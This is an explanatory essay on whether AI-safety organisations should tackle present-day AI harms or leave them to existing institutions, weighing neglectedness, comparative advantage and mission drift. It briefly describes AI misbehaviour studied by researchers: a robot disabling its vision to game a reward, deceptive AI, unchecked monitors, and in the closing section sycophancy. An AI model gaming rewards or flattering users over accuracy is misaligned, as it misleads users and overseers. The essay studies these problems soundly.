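# Should AI-safety organisations take on present-day social harms or leave them to existing institutions?

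## The two groups of organisations and how they came to divide the work

AI-safety organisations exist to prevent extreme harm from advanced artificial intelligence through research, policy work or campaigning. Extreme harm means human extinction, permanent loss of human control, or a catastrophe of similar size, and the chance of it is called extreme AI risk. AI systems now in use also cause more familiar harms, such as when a lender's software unfairly turns down borrowers. Regulators, courts, unions and charities were responsible for dealing with discrimination, privacy and abuse long before AI played any part in them, and still are. For about a decade, researchers, funders and campaigners have argued over whether AI-safety organisations should also work on these present-day harms or leave them to those institutions.

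Suppose eight researchers study how a very capable AI system might deceive the people who run it, and a foundation offers to pay them to spend a year on hiring software that ranks women below equally qualified men. They could probably do the work, since they know how to test a model for behaviour its makers never intended, and the software is harming applicants now. But sex discrimination in hiring is already illegal in many countries, with regulators to enforce the law, while so few people study deceptive AI that losing eight of them would make a noticeable difference to the field. If the researchers decline, they may look indifferent to people who are suffering today, and they miss a chance to learn how AI systems go wrong in actual workplaces.

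### Who belongs where

Well-known AI-safety organisations include the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, the Future of Life Institute, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began at Oxford. An existing institution is any regulator, court, union, charity, foundation or research centre that already has a mandate or a record on a social problem. For the hiring software, existing institutions would include the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a civil-rights group such as the American Civil Liberties Union, and the AI Now Institute in New York, which studies how AI affects people today.

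AI Now also belongs to AI ethics, the research and advocacy community concerned mainly with fairness, accountability and the present effects of AI. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) writes that the two fields differ mostly in emphasis. AI ethics concentrates on problems such as bias, deepfakes, privacy and energy use, and AI safety on AI that could rival humanity for control. Outsiders can find the two hard to tell apart. Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who went to work on safety at OpenAI in 2022, had believed only months earlier that the terms were more or less synonyms. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic employ safety researchers but also build and sell AI systems, so they fit neither group well.

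### From the Singularity Institute to the politics of 2026

Eliezer Yudkowsky, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. By MIRI's own account, its original goal was to speed progress towards machines smarter than people. On its tax forms, the institute said its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", wording that Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates to 2000–2006. By about 2003, Yudkowsky had concluded that getting such a machine to share human values was a problem in its own right. The institute turned most of its research to that problem, now called alignment, and took its present name in 2013.

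The research was very narrow. In a September 2016 Q&A, MIRI listed three groups of technical problems: how to specify a system that reliably pursues a fixed goal, how to give it the goal its makers intend, and how to keep it safe when the programmers make mistakes. One exercise concerned a machine whose only aim is to maximise the number of diamonds in the world. Nobody knew how to specify that aim so that it would still refer to diamonds after the machine had revised its theory of physics.

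MIRI kept to questions far from the concerns of a personnel department partly because they were neglected, meaning that they received few resources for the size of the problem. According to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), only "a handful of people" were working on them, and MIRI itself ran on about $1 million a year. Someone could accept this reasoning and still think biased software is important.

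In June 2016, researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which brought safety research much closer to ordinary engineering. It set out five problems that people could study through experiments on the machine-learning systems of the day. The paper is about accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour caused by a badly chosen objective, careless training or another mistake in building the system. It illustrates the five problems with an office cleaning robot. The robot may knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way. If it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it may disable its own vision. It cannot ask a human about every object it wants to throw out. It must learn without dangerous experiments, such as putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. Finally, habits that worked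 on a factory floor may do damage in an office.

The authors chose that scope openly. In the introduction they strongly support work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, and then turn to accidents. Near the end they return to these topics as related problems, give a few references for each (six for fairness), and note that many of them overlap with accidents. The hiring software shows how large the overlap can be. A program that learns from a firm's past decisions can come to prefer men without anybody intending it. The harm comes from bad data and a badly chosen objective, which puts it very near the authors' own definition of an accident. The line they drew between safety and fairness reflected their choice of topic more than a difference between the kinds of harm.

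Four months later, Crawford, a Microsoft researcher, and Calo, a law professor, published *There is a blind spot in AI research* (2016) in *Nature*. They had helped to organise four White House workshops on AI, and they argued that fears about future AI were distracting researchers from the systems that doctors, judges, lenders and employers were already using. There was no agreed method for assessing how those systems affected people over time.

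Crawford and Calo's most instructive example is a program for predicting complications of pneumonia, which advised doctors to send patients with asthma home although such patients are at high risk. The hospital had always sent them straight to intensive care, so they seldom appeared in the records as needing further care, and the program wrongly learned to classify them as low-risk. Amodei and colleagues could fairly have classed this as an accident. Crawford and Calo wanted someone to look beyond the program, at the hospital's guidelines and at the insurance policies that shape patient records. That is work for lawyers, sociologists and anthropologists, and they asked governments, foundations and companies to fund much more of it. Their request gives little reason to think that a team of mathematicians should do the work. They documented the harm but did not measure the distraction they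 complained of.

The quarrel reached a much larger public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model. More than 30,000 people signed, and other researchers on AI's effects on society objected that the letter overlooked harms the industry was already causing, as Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) recount in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) noted that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had not signed. A second open letter on extreme AI risk, headed by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, followed the same spring. By then the term "AI safety" had also changed meaning. It used to refer to practical matters such as keeping self-driving cars from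 crashing, according to ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia* (2023).

Meanwhile, MIRI had changed its methods. By 2020 its leaders had grown pessimistic about their technical research, and from 2023 they put much of their effort into talking to politicians and the public. In 2025 its staff drafted an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than any human. MIRI now calls for a halt to all AI development until somebody solves alignment. Its purpose is as narrow as it was in 2016, but a campaign to stop an industry needs allies, which its technical research did not.

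There are now more possible allies, including some unlikely ones. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes* (2026), notes that Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren ended up on the same side of an AI bill. Justen also discloses that his own employer takes money from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI-safety work, so he has ties to one of the groups the guide describes. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for the American broadcaster NPR, writes that the contest is no longer between two sides but among many competing voices and ideologies. All these people would see which topic the eight researchers with the hiring offer chose.

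### The trouble with "near-term" and "long-term"

Writers on the dispute have mostly grouped the parties by the time frame they focus on. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called them presentists, who want attention on existing and near-term AI, and futurists, who want it on the potential for radically transformative AI later on.

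Motives differ considerably within each camp. On Baum's account, most AI researchers are presentists, and many of them simply regard talk of far-off machines as untestable and bad for their reputations. The computer scientist Andrew Ng compared worrying about such machines to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Some of these researchers see their job as advancing the technology, and have no more interest in auditing hiring software than in preventing extinction. Some futurists just want to build a general intelligence. Others believe that future lives count as much as present ones. Because there may be vastly more future lives, they think anything that could change civilisation's course outweighs nearly everything else. Baum notes the irony that the principle of equality that makes people oppose racial bias also leads these futurists to set racial bias aside.

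Baum wanted a different division, between people who develop AI for its benefit to society and people who develop it for its intellectual interest. He offered *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as an example of common ground, because Amodei had told an interviewer that its problems mattered for both near-term and long-term systems. The new division may well reduce the bickering, but it does not help much with the hiring offer, because the eight researchers already care what AI does to society and still have only one year to spend.

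A year after Baum, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called the apparent disconnect between the two sets of issues a mistake. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, then took the labels themselves apart. They found that writers use the pair to answer four separate questions at once:

- **Capabilities:** does the problem come from AI that exists now, or from AI that is much more advanced?
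- **Impacts:** do the effects on society fall immediately, or far in the future?
- **Certainty:** how well does anyone understand the problem?
- **Extremity:** should research cover harms of every size, or put the very large ones first?

Each of the four answers is a matter of degree, and one does not determine the others. Biased hiring software, for example, runs on present technology, but if every large employer relied on it for thirty years, its long-term effect might be to make inequalities permanent. Prunkl and Whittlestone worried that researchers were neglecting questions of this sort because these belong to neither camp.

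They also placed some institutions on a chart of capabilities against impacts. AI Now was in the corner for present systems and present effects. The Centre for the Governance of AI dealt mostly with the long-run effects of both present and future systems, and Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence covered much more of the chart. So even in 2020 the organisations did not divide neatly into two groups.

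Treating the four questions as one has led people to rebut claims their opponents had not made. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had made extreme AI risk famous, with a survey suggesting that experts did not expect superhuman AI any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument had never depended on its coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the disagreement was more about whether work on the problem today is important and likely to achieve anything. They suspect that much of the wider divide comes from a conflict between two reasonable wishes, to work on harms that might be enormous and to work on harms that people understand well. This conflict is closer to what the eight researchers have to decide, and a forecast of when superhuman AI will arrive cannot settle it.

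The label "long-term" has since become misleading because forecasts have shortened. According to Häggström, the most ambitious forecast of 2020 gave a median of about three decades until the decisive breakthrough. By 2024 many estimates had fallen below ten years, and he proposed dropping the term because many leading experts thought the breakthrough might happen within the decade. Häggström places himself mostly on the safety side, but Bristow and colleagues, who try to stand outside both camps, also object to the term. They object to "near-term" as well, because bias and inequality will persist for the foreseeable future. They also oppose reserving "safety" for extinction risks, because a person whom the police wrongly identify by algorithm has suffered a failure of safety too.

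Forecasts in 2026 still differ widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median forecast among superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) was that AI would outdo strong professionals at every mainly non-physical job in 2047. However, Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) found that superforecasters had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress more than AI experts had.

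### Four answers to the hiring offer

People who have thought about the division of work tend to defend one of four positions, and each gives the eight researchers different advice.

- **Leave present-day harms to existing institutions:** decline, because regulators, unions and charities already have this job and hardly anyone else has yours.
- **Take on present-day harms:** accept, because work on the harms of current systems also helps to prevent extreme ones.
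- **Put present-day harms first, under other leadership:** the money should go to people who already work with those the software hurts.
- **Keep separate organisations and run joint campaigns:** stay with your own research, and join the civil-rights groups in pressing for laws that both of you want.

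## The case for leaving present-day harms to existing institutions

People who would advise the eight researchers to turn down the hiring offer can agree that biased software does real damage. Their argument is about where a small group's next hour of work does the most good:

1. Extreme AI risk is very large, because it threatens everyone alive now and everyone who might live later.
2. Few people work on reducing it.
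3. Present-day harms already have institutions with the money and the mandate to deal with them.
4. The more work a problem already receives, the less the next hour adds.
5. So a small group's next hour does more good when it goes to extreme AI risk.

It is easy to overlook the claim about diminishing returns, but the conclusion does not follow without it.

One argument for this division of labour is that few people work on AI safety, while present-day harms already have a field of their own. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, judged that AI safety was highly neglected and that its own planned activities would not duplicate those of other funders. The field has grown a good deal since, but Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimated that climate philanthropy in 2023 was about 20 times as large as AI-safety philanthropy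 in 2024. Coefficient Giving was appealing for donors at the time, and the argument needs a comparison with funding for work on bias, job loss and abuse rather than climate. Carlini's *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* describes a large field of "Responsible AI" that has warned about harm to real people for over a decade.

Supporters draw on three considerations and often conflate them. Neglectedness is about how much money and labour a problem already has. Comparative advantage is about which party gives up least elsewhere by doing a task. Mission drift is the worry that an organisation that takes on a second job will gradually move away from its founding purpose. These considerations can support different conclusions, since a crowded problem might include one task that only AI-safety researchers know how to do.

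### What the next dollar buys

80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, has turned neglectedness into a formula. In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, the good done by one extra dollar is the product of three factors:

good done per extra dollar = scale × solvability × neglectedness

Scale is the good done by solving 1 per cent of the problem. Solvability is the percentage of the problem solved by increasing resources by 1 per cent. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one extra dollar increases those resources. When you multiply the three, the percentages cancel and leave the good done per extra dollar. Small fields score well on neglectedness because a dollar adds 1 per cent to a budget of $100 but a hundredth of 1 per cent to a budget of $10,000.

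The charity thinks that returns most likely diminish logarithmically, because people take the best opportunities first. On that assumption, the good done by total spending S is

G = k ln(S)

where k reflects how large the problem is and how readily it yields to effort. The slope of this curve gives the good done by the next dollar:

dG/dS = k/S

Every doubling of S adds about 0.69k, whether spending goes from $1 million to $2 million or from $1 billion to $2 billion.

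Suppose, to use invented figures, that the world spends $200 million a year on extreme AI risk and $5 billion a year on discrimination in employment, and that k is the same for both. The next dollar then yields k/200 million on extreme AI risk and k/5 billion on discrimination. That is 25 times as much on extreme AI risk, so on these figures the eight researchers should decline.

But most of the $5 billion might go to court cases and training courses that have nothing to do with software. If only $100 million is spent on discrimination by AI systems, the next dollar there yields k/100 million. The ratio then becomes 1 to 2, and the researchers should accept.

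That reversal is poorly supported because it reduces the spending figure but keeps k at the size of the whole problem. 80,000 Hours advises readers to assess scale and neglectedness for the same problem, so anyone who narrows the problem for one has to re-estimate the other. The table assumes that k shrinks in proportion to AI's share of the harm.

| What counts as the present-day harm | Its k | Its spending | Next dollar: extreme AI risk to present-day harm |
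|---|---|---|---|
| All employment discrimination | k | $5 billion | 25 to 1 |
| The AI-caused part, with k left unchanged by mistake | k | $100 million | 1 to 2 |
| The AI-caused part, if it is 2% of the harm | 0.02k | $100 million | 25 to 1 |
| The AI-caused part, if it is 10% of the harm | 0.1k | $100 million | 5 to 1 |
| The AI-caused part, if it is 50% of the harm | 0.5k | $100 million | 1 to 1 |

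Narrowing the problem therefore strengthens the case for taking it on only if AI's share of the harm is larger than its share of the money. In this example, software would have to cause half of all employment discrimination for the two cause areas to rank equally. Real budgets are much harder to divide.

Supporters think k is far larger for extreme AI risk than for present-day harms, but the estimate depends heavily on how likely they think a catastrophe is. One reader who objected to MIRI's 2024 communications strategy put the chance of human extinction from AI below 20 per cent, and believed several people at MIRI put it above 80 per cent. Moving from 80 to 20 per cent divides k by four, which is not nearly enough to reverse a ratio of 25 to 1. Moving from 80 per cent to one in ten thousand divides k by 8,000, which would reverse the ratio unless k was enormous to begin with. It probably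 would be enormous for 80,000 Hours, because the charity measures scale mainly by a problem's effect on future generations.

### Problems that do not fit the curve

The logarithmic curve fits some problems poorly. *Against neglectedness* points to those where work does little good until it is complete, such as eliminating an infectious disease. Safe superhuman AI may be another, if a machine that shares nearly all human values turns out to be as dangerous as one that shares none. Getting 90 per cent of the way would then achieve nothing, and early dollars would do no more good than late ones.

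The discussion beneath *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* explains how uncertainty about the threshold partly restores the k/S curve. Suppose that a problem disappears once total spending, S, passes some threshold, and that this threshold is equally likely to fall within any doubling between $1 million and $1 trillion. There are about twenty doublings in that range, so each adds about a 5 per cent chance of success. Each doubling also costs twice as much as the one before it, so the chance of success per dollar is inversely proportional to S, as in the k/S curve.

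In the same discussion, a commenter describes the curve as essentially an ignorance prior, meaning what you assume before you know how a problem is structured. People did know how the COVID-19 vaccine problem was structured. Raising spending from $1 million to $2 million could not have paid for delivering doses to billions of people, but raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion could have. The vaccine was completely neglected when the virus appeared, but a small donor could have done very little about it directly.

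Other problems are like the article's example of a heap of rubbish in a garden. The tenth load costs about as much to haul away as the first, so past spending doesn't change how much the next dollar achieves. Some present-day harms may be like this. If a charity helps victims of deepfake abuse get images off the internet, and each case takes a caseworker two days, the thousandth victim gains as much as the first. The formula would wrongly give that charity a lower score for being large.

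80,000 Hours accepts that returns can increase, but expects this mostly inside organisations, where a tenth employee may make the other nine more productive, and seldom across a whole problem. Legislation looks like an exception to steady returns, since votes for a bill achieve nothing until there are enough to pass it.

A more serious difficulty for supporters is that people may neglect a problem because nobody knows how to attack it. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who recalled that this was why nobody at Bell Labs worked on time travel or teleportation. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI wrote that alignment research had made little progress compared with what the problem required and was very unlikely to succeed in time. If that is right, k may be small for technical research however few people do it. 80,000 Hours similarly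 says that neglect is a good sign only when others stay away for bad reasons, though it believes they often do, because society undervalues future generations. Both explanations for neglect could be true of alignment, and the number of researchers doesn't show which matters more. MIRI responded to the poor prospects for alignment research by putting more of its effort into policy and communications, which still left bias and job loss to others.

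The eight researchers can also contribute labour, which is different from money. In reply to *Against neglectedness*, 80,000 Hours suggested treating a field's effective resources as the square root of its funding multiplied by the square root of its talent. Putting that into the logarithmic curve gives k/2 times the logarithm of funding plus k/2 times the logarithm of talent. The next researcher then yields k/(2T), where T is the number of researchers already at work, and this does not depend on funding. On this model, the researchers should compare how many people work on each problem and ignore the budgets.

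Finally, a field that gets plenty of attention can still contain neglected work. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* gives the example of climate change, a well-funded cause in which only a few organisations work on preserving rainforests. Similarly, many lawyers bring discrimination cases, but perhaps very few people can work out why a particular model ranks women lower. A total for the whole field would not show that gap. Whether the eight researchers should fill it depends on who else could.

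### Who gives up least

Because of comparative advantage, it can make sense to leave a job to someone who is worse at it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the eight researchers could complete either 12 audits of hiring software or 6 studies of deceptive AI in a year, and that a civil-rights group's technical team could complete either 8 audits or 1 study. The researchers are better at both tasks, but they would have to give up 4 studies to complete 8 audits, while the civil-rights team would give up only 1.

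MIRI applies this reasoning even to work close to its mission. Its communications team does not organise protests or build demonstrations of frightening AI abilities, because neither is among its strengths and other groups are already doing both. The case for leaving employment law to lawyers is even stronger, because that work is much further from MIRI's mission.

Job loss is probably the clearest case for leaving a present-day harm to existing institutions. *Labor participation is an alignment risk* argues that alignment should concern itself with falling employment, but a commenter replied that the problem was economic and political and unrelated to the skills of AI people. Someone in AI had already written about unemployment. In *The Robots, AI, and Unemployment Anti-FAQ*, Yudkowsky (2013) set out to show that AI was not to blame for the jobs that had failed to return after the 2008 recession.

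Yudkowsky's main argument uses hot dogs to show how workers displaced by automation can move to other jobs. If a sausage takes 2 units of labour and a bun takes 1, then 30 units make 10 hot dogs in buns. When a machine halves the labour in each sausage, some workers move to the bakery, and the same 30 units make 15 hot dogs. Farming similarly shrank from 95 per cent of the population to 2 per cent without leaving everyone else out of work. If people were no longer finding new jobs, Yudkowsky reasoned, something other than automation must have changed, such as monetary policy, licensing rules or taxes on the low-paid.

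Yudkowsky admitted that he knew less about macroeconomics than about AI. A commenter complained that his text had ignored the economists who made the best case on the other side, and said that the trucking industry alone employed about 3 per cent of the American population. Yudkowsky called the comment the most impressive argument for its position he had seen anywhere. A labour economist would probably have come across the argument before publishing.

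A weakness of comparative advantage as a guide is that it assigns a task to someone without ensuring that they do it. If the civil-rights group has no technical team, it cannot carry out its 8 audits, and if the researchers also refuse, nobody examines the hiring software. Supporters can reply that the foundation could use its grant to hire such a team. That is a good answer if existing institutions can find suitable people to hire, which is a factual question that cannot be settled by theory alone.

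People within AI-safety organisations also disagree about what their organisation's advantage is. When MIRI moved towards policy and communications, one staff member argued in a dissenting footnote that research was the institute's "greater comparative advantage" in the medium to long term. The staff member wanted more technical work to support regulation, including research on measuring whether AI systems meet safety standards. This work would also be useful to regulators concerned with present-day harms.

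### Keeping to one purpose

Suppose the eight researchers accept the offer, but only for a year. They hire someone who knows employment law. Newspapers cover the audit, job applicants write to thank them, and the foundation offers a second grant. Their work on deceptive AI brings no such rewards, since success would mean a disaster did not happen. Nobody decides to give that work up, but after three years half the staff are people who joined to do something else.

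This fear underlies the argument from mission drift, and it gives safety organisations a reason to decline auditing work even if a year of auditing would do slightly more good than a year of research. A simpler argument is that focus helps with execution. MIRI's communications team made this argument in 2024 and said it already lacked the time to make progress on everything it wanted to do.

However, MIRI's history makes it hard to turn this into a rule. MIRI originally aimed to speed up the development of smarter-than-human AI, assuming that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. If it had stuck to that goal, it would have stayed on a course it came to regard as disastrous. It has changed its methods several times since, and says it should simply drop any of its characteristic beliefs or strategies that turns out to be wrong.

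Defenders of focus can answer that MIRI made these changes deliberately, after deciding that its earlier plans had failed. Drift happens when an organisation follows the available money or applause without making such a decision. That reply seems to meet the objection, but it limits what the argument can show. The argument gives researchers a reason to refuse a grant that merely happens to be on offer, but not if careful thought has convinced them that auditing is the better use of their time.

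### How far supporters rely on the size of the risk

The existence of regulators and charities is, in theory, an important part of the case for a narrow focus, but people who defend that focus often say little about them. AISafety.info, a question-and-answer site run by specialists and volunteers, discusses several present-day harms in a group of answers headed *Isn't the real concern that people will misuse AI?*. It calls unemployment a real concern but says it concentrates elsewhere because a superintelligence able to outcompete many people for work might also be able to kill everyone. On bias, it says it chose extreme AI risk because that danger is imminent and of the greatest importance. Deepfakes are also not among the risks it concentrates on.

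The answer on bias also cites the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who has worked on AI ethics for years and asks whether we should ignore future rises in sea level because climate change is already causing droughts. The comparison is a good reply to someone who wants to drop extreme AI risk altogether. It is a weaker defence of specialising, because it suggests that society should deal with both problems but doesn't settle who should deal with which. The site adds that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, helps with both.

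AISafety.info's *Isn't the real concern AI-enabled surveillance?* argues that preventing misuse is not enough, because well-meaning developers could also cause a catastrophe by accident. It mentions that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, reports on AI-enabled surveillance in democracies and autocracies, but it does not conclude from this that existing institutions are handling the problem well.

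The same answer quotes the alignment researcher Buck Shlegeris, who thinks the risks of AI-enabled totalitarianism are "at least 10% as important" as the ones he works on. If we take that to mean k is one-tenth as large, the next dollar should go to preventing totalitarianism whenever that work receives less than a tenth of the money spent on the risks he works on. Even a supporter's estimate of importance therefore cannot settle the matter without spending figures, which the site does not give. Another answer, AISafety.info's *What about technological unemployment from AI?*, gives no reason for the site's priorities. It discusses how quickly jobs might disappear and suggests that windfall clauses, under which AI companies would share very large profits, might ease the transition.

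Yudkowsky relied even more heavily on the size of the risk. He wrote that asking what a superintelligence would do to the job market was like asking what would happen to US-China trade if the Moon crashed into the Earth. He also thought AI would probably improve itself far beyond human level before moderately capable machines had time to push people out of the economy. Cold Takes' *Technological unemployment AI vs most important century AI* argues more cautiously that by the time AI can do everything low-skilled workers do, its stranger effects may already be the bigger worry.

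These arguments depend on a forecast of how AI will develop. Yudkowsky's forecast implied that a long period in which AI could disrupt work but was still well short of taking over was unlikely, and there has now been at least some such period. More importantly, if extreme AI risk is as large and as close as these writers believe, they would have reason to work on it even if nobody were working on bias, so they hardly need to mention regulators and charities. These arguments are therefore unlikely to persuade readers who doubt the size of the risk, although those readers might still give some weight to the argument from neglectedness.

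### Malaria and farm animals

Effective altruists, who try to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, would also compare work on present-day AI harms with causes outside AI. A donor who decides that extreme AI risk is overrated could spend the money on reducing bias in software, but only if that would do more good than the alternatives. These include buying mosquito nets for families at risk of malaria and paying for campaigns against factory farming, on which 80,000 Hours estimates the world spends under $100 million a year.

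Much of the dispute rests on the assumption that there is a fixed amount of money for AI and the only question is how to divide it. A donor who cares equally about all suffering would not reserve money for AI. They would weigh helping an applicant who loses a job because a program wrongly rejects them against helping a child who may die of malaria.

One reply is that AI harms grow as companies adopt the technology, so early work on rules and standards could have effects that mosquito nets do not. That may be true, but it needs evidence, and work on AI bias and work on extreme AI risk should have to meet the same standard of proof. A second reply is that donors can quickly move money from AI to malaria, but people who have spent ten years studying neural networks cannot quickly become malaria specialists. 80,000 Hours says that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact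 of the median. If the eight researchers are excellent at testing models and would be ordinary at public health, auditing hiring software might well be the best thing they could do about suffering today. The comparison with malaria is therefore a much stronger argument against funding work on present-day AI harms than against researchers doing it.

### Using job loss as a hook

Some campaigners take up present-day harms as a tactic. They think people who would dismiss talk of extinction will listen to a warning about their jobs, and can be persuaded of the larger danger later. Many defenders of a narrow focus object that this tactic is dishonest and does not work.

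MIRI adopted the opposite policy in 2024. It wanted to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and advisers told its communications manager to be more diplomatic. MIRI refused for three reasons. First, many organisations were already building coalitions and trading concessions, some with staff who agreed with MIRI in private but said something weaker in public, so candour was the neglected approach. Second, audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them. Third, a demand as drastic as a worldwide shutdown will not succeed unless politicians understand the reason for it. MIRI accepted that it might lose some invitations by being blunt.

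In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, MIRI's president, Nate Soares, gives the fullest version of the argument. He warns that people who argue from issues they privately consider secondary tend to sound slightly off, and listeners conclude that they are confused or hiding something. He also considers the tactic unnecessary. At one dinner, guests worried about AI brought up terrorists, and an elected official answered that he was more afraid of self-improving AI that might wipe out humanity and could exist within three years. Soares adds that there may be no time to lead people gradually from familiar worries to superintelligence. His evidence comes mostly from his own meetings, and officials who agree to dine with people worried about AI are probably more open to the subject than their colleagues.

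A former worker at PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, came to a similar view. The campaigner had expected people recruited through other concerns about AI to come to care about extinction, just as some people become vegan for the environment and later come to care about animals. PauseAI persuaded the organisers of Artists Against Generative AI, a Facebook group with about 80,000 members, to share its material, but nobody took it up. Media campaigns about copyright also attracted little attention. The campaigner now wants extinction at the front of everything the group does, including protests about narrower issues. When PauseAI protested that Google DeepMind had broken safety commitments made at a summit in Seoul, its signs and speeches gave extinction as a major reason to care.

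This is one person's account of a few campaigns, and the campaigner is not sure why they failed. The artists may have disliked the material or not seen it. Controlled experiments on messages would be better evidence.

The charge of dishonesty is also narrower than its supporters sometimes suggest, because it applies only to a group that talks about job loss while thinking it unimportant. An organisation that considers both dangers serious can say so honestly, and Soares himself accepts that job loss and bioterrorism are real issues. His more general objection, that the remedies are different, applies to sincere campaigners as well. A government could ban deepfakes and retrain every truck driver while leaving AI companies free to build a superintelligence.

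## The case for AI-safety organisations taking on present-day harms

People who would advise the eight researchers to accept the hiring offer think this division of labour separates work that belongs together. They make three independent arguments. The first is that the word "safety", in ordinary use, covers an unfair rejection as well as a catastrophe. The second is that the faults of today's systems may be early forms of the faults people fear in later ones. The third is that present-day harms may themselves make a catastrophe more likely.

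### What "safety" means

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. They call this the Safety Conception. They think many researchers would probably agree with it if asked, but people in the field often talk and act as if AI safety were only or mainly about catastrophes from future systems.

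They argue that a good definition should explain why the field's central projects belong together, and that using it should help to reduce harm. On the first point, they note that most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models. Methods for making a model resist hostile inputs, or for working out what happens inside it, are much the same whether the harm is large or small. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training text. Restricting the field to future catastrophes would split research on the same cause between two fields.

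For the second test, Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare two imagined research communities, one that ranks projects solely by how much harm they are likely to prevent and one that automatically puts future catastrophes first. In the latter, two teams could run similar experiments, and only the team that connected its results to future systems would count as doing safety research. In that community, AI companies could also talk about safety while resisting effective rules on what they sell.

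The definition almost guarantees the result of this comparison, because someone who can pick the best project from a long list will do at least as well as someone limited to part of it, provided that they can rank the projects accurately and that breadth has no drawbacks. Defenders of a narrow focus reject these assumptions when they appeal to comparative advantage and mission drift. An organisation can specialise within a broad field, just as a heart surgeon can refer a patient with a bad knee to a colleague.

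Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider the worry that research on catastrophes would suffer. They answer that it would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it prevented more harm than the alternatives. They suspect that it would not prevent more. Whether they are right depends on the size of the risk and what the next hour of work can achieve, which no definition can settle.

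The definition matters more when someone uses the label to decide whom to fund or consult. A legislature that invites "AI safety experts" and hears only about extinction gets a partial account. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want the two kinds of research to appear in the same conferences and journals, and they want AI companies to stop running separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. They also ask AI-safety funders to consider research that does not mention catastrophe. These are reasonable requests to make of a whole field, but a small group such as MIRI could accept all of them and still work only on superintelligence.

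The definition also leaves out some of what rejected job applicants might want. Harding and Kirk-Giannini place justice for people whom AI has already harmed mostly outside AI safety, along with many questions about power and legitimacy. The eight researchers would be doing safety work if they tested the hiring software to prevent unfair rejections next year, but not if they won compensation for last year's applicants.

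### What accident investigators found

A more practical version of the argument is that researchers who ignore present-day harms will misunderstand safety itself. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, written at the AI Now Institute, Raji and Dobbe (2024) looked for real cases of three of the problems that Amodei and colleagues had illustrated with a cleaning robot.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited" illustrates the problem of learning without dangerous experiments with two self-driving car crashes in which people did not use the safeguards they had. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The software had not identified a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, and the operator, who was supposed to step in, was distracted by a phone. Uber's managers could review operators' behaviour but rarely did. The US National Transportation Safety Board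 blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In a fatal Tesla crash in Florida two years earlier, the car had failed to tell the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have overridden the system but relied on it too heavily.

Their medical case concerns supervision when good feedback is scarce. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a version of IBM's Watson meant to advise on cancer treatment. Privacy laws prevented Watson from using patients' records, so it relied on official guidelines and journal articles. Its advice was often too general to help, and the programme closed before any doctor was confident enough to use Watson on patients.

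The Netflix case fits the original framework least well, because the framework covers only unintended harm. Netflix deliberately released subscribers' records for a contest to improve its film recommendations, and the people who gained from the release did not bear the risk. Subscribers sued over the exposure of their private information. Raji and Dobbe conclude that researchers need to study power and engineering practice as well as reward functions. Dobbe's *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) extends the criticism to the International AI Safety Report.

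A few chosen cases cannot show how often safety measures fail for these reasons. They are still relevant to people worried about extreme AI risk, because a company could build an excellent monitor for deceptive AI and then, like Uber's managers, seldom look at it. But an existing institution, the Safety Board, had already investigated both crashes, so the eight researchers could learn a good deal from its reports without investigating any crashes themselves.

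### How approval training produces flattery

Sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with what a user believes at the expense of accuracy, is a useful test of the technical argument. It harms people now, for example when a chatbot confirms a patient's mistaken idea about a medicine. It also resembles a failure that alignment researchers have long feared, in which a machine learns to win its overseers' approval instead of doing what they want.

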